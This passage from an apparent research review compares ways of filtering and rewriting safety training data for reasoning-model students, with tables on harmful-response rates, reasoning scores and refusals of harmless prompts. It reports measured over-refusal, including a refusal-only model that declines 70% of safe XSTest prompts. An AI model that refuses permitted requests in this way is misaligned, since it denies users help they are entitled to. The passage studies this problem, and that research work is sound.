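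But requiring all five responses to be safe was unusually strict. A prompt that the student answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, so the filter mostly kept prompts that the student already handled well. Requiring only one safe response out of five would keep 97% of those half-safe prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this filter, but weaker evidence against refusal-preserving filters in general.

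### Prompts with no acceptable answer

A filter that accepts refusals can still lose the prompts where refusals are most needed. When López-Ávila and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) produced no refusal that WildGuard accepted. *ThinkSafe* lost only 0.16% of its harmful samples with the same model. The subject is a likely reason, since Qwen3-8B normally refuses just 9.5% of these political requests. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions reduced the loss to 79 prompts (0.20%). The researchers claim only that this kept difficult examples in the data, not that it improved the final student.

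Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, measured what happens to a student when such prompts drop out. They had each model write safety-related requests and answer them, then used a classifier to find unsafe answers. They either discarded these examples or rewrote the answers as safe ones. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks, such as maths and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the examples. The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses across five tasks, with three runs of each experiment:

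| Safety data in the mix | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| The model's own answers, unsafe ones included | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers discarded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58% | 0.50% |

This comparison separates the effect of the new prompts from that of the filter better than the others do. For Llama, adding safety prompts with unchecked answers lowered the harmful rate by 0.3 points, and discarding the unsafe answers lowered it by another point. Rewriting them lowered it by a further 4.4 points. OLMo was already so safe that no version made much difference.

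The safety share was always 10%, so the benefit of rewriting doesn't come from more safety data. But the mix of prompts also changed, because the researchers drew up to half of the safety examples from prompts the model had originally answered unsafely, though less than a tenth of its original answers were unsafe. Llama's improvement therefore reflects both better answers and more training on difficult prompts. Fang and colleagues measured only harmfulness and task accuracy, so their best model may refuse more harmless requests than the others.

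Safety data with poor answers can be worse than no safety data. Replacing Llama's own data with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised the harmful rate from 6.28% to 31.60%. The researchers attribute this increase to inadequate checking of public datasets.

### Checking answers to harmless prompts

López-Ávila and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of a response check. They wrote about 5,000 harmless political questions that resembled harmful ones and added them, with answers, to a set of refusals. In one version, they used Qwen3-8B's answers unchecked. In the other, they generated new answers and kept only those that WildGuard did not classify as refusals. The two versions shared 4,961 questions, and the check brought no significant further improvement.

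The arithmetic predicts this for a model that seldom refuses harmless questions. In another of their datasets, made of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the response check rejected only 63 of 12,018 answers. The training method may also have reduced the effect, because for harmless prompts the student learned to match the original model's probabilities instead of imitating the stored answers directly.

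A second comparison gave a larger difference. The researchers replaced 5,000 examples from SafeChain, an existing dataset whose answers came from another model, with checked answers from Qwen3-8B itself. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2% with one set of refusals, and from 25.2% to 4.4% with another. Harmful responses rose modestly. The harmful prompts stayed the same within each comparison, so they can't explain the change, but the researchers changed both the model that wrote the answers and the check. Given the result for the political questions, the change of model probably mattered more. The smaller reduction should be treated with some caution because two otherwise identical runs differed by as much as 8 points on this test.

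The harmless questions themselves clearly helped. Adding the unchecked political set cut refusals of new harmless questions near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the matching harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

### The case for the ordinary filter

The main argument for an ordinary filter is that it gives cleaner data, but its effect on ability varied in the comparisons of released models and agents. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training only on agent runs that passed their checks used half the data and gave a higher score on harder tasks than training on the full set (55.4 against 53.2), with about the same score on easier ones. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), students trained on filtered spreadsheet runs scored 44.0%, against 43.0% for those trained on unfiltered runs. A refusal-preserving filter can keep most of any benefit because it applies the same correctness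 check to every prompt labeled "harmless".

Ordinary filters also remove false refusals, and López-Ávila and colleagues show why a builder might worry about putting refusals back. These are their results for Qwen3-8B after 12 passes through the data, averaged over two runs for the trained models:

| Training data | Political manipulation refused | Harmful responses on general tests | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
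|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Refusals and the model's own checked answers to harmless prompts | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

The model trained only on refusals looks extremely safe, but the last column shows that it also refuses harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated this over-refusal, but harmful responses on the general tests returned to near their original level. Much of the apparent safety gain outside politics had come from refusing too much. The last two rows use slightly different sets of refusals, so the comparison isn't exact.

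This is a strong argument against training on refusals alone, but a weaker one against a refusal-preserving filter, because such a filter also removes refusals of harmless prompts and keeps helpful answers to them. The model in the last row still refused most requests for political manipulation, as it was trained to do.

A builder could also filter for correctness first and train for safety later. The builder can then use carefully chosen harmful prompts and leave the large maths and code datasets alone, but the later training may damage the student's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning reasoning students on 1,000 safety examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had the student rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. The table shows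 their results alongside one from *ThinkSafe*. The harmful rates for the s1.1 models come from BeaverTails prompts, and the last one comes from HarmBench.

| Student | Later safety data | Harmful responses | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Short, fixed trace and refusal | 60.4% → 0.8% | 63.4 → 32.5 |
| s1.1-32B | Long safety traces from an R1 model | 60.4% → 30.8% | 63.4 → 56.3 |
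| s1.1-7B | Short, fixed trace and refusal | 55.1% → 1.2% | 57.8 → 18.5 |
| s1.1-7B | The same data, rewritten by the student | 55.1% → 1.9% | 57.8 → 48.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | The student's own refusals and answers | 57.0% → 40.2% | 69.2 → 69.6 |

Adding safety later can therefore greatly weaken a student's reasoning, but much of the loss depends on who writes the examples. Rewriting them recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning that the 7B student had lost and kept it almost as safe. The last student lost no reasoning but remained far less safe than the others.

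*ThinkSafe* offers a mathematical reason for this. Let *p* be the student's original distribution of answers, α the share of them that pass the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any distribution *r* of acceptable training answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training answers from the student's usual ones. The term −ln α is the divergence due to filtering alone, as in the earlier calculation. The last term is additional divergence, which is zero only if the training answers have the same distribution as the student's own safe ones. Using another model's answers usually increases this term, and an instruction to refuse can too. The formula describes the training data, so a smaller divergence isn't guaranteed to preserve reasoning.

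The success of *STAR-S* and *ThinkSafe* partly supports adding safety later, because both start with models that have already learned to reason. But both also need a rule that accepts refusals, so postponing safety training only postpones the need for a filter that keeps them. Adding safety later may also work less well for a student that never learned to refuse. *ThinkSafe* warns that its method assumes some earlier safety training. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, built from a maths model, still gave harmful responses to 53% of HarmBench prompts after *ThinkSafe* training, down from 67%. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B improved more, from 68% to 40%.

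Later training can undo some of the safety stage's effect, as it did for Tülu 3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the released versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final reinforcement learning stage, unsafe answers on the AILuminate benchmark rose from 4.8% to 9.8% for the ordinary chat model and from 13.8% to 15.3% for the reasoning model. On a second benchmark, however, the reasoning model improved slightly over the same stages.

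Reinforcement learning can also be used for the late safety stage. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that it balanced safety and reasoning better than supervised fine-tuning, whose results depended heavily on the dataset. Latif and colleagues used a related approach to make a 3B reasoning model safer with only 30 training prompts, while largely preserving its maths ability. Their reward turns the refusal-preserving rule into a graded score, which is higher for helpful answers to harmless prompts and for safe answers to harmful ones. On harmful prompts, the final answer counts for 75% of the score and the trace for 25%. A response that writes a complete harmful plan in its trace and then refuses therefore scores 0.75, while one that is safe throughout scores 1.
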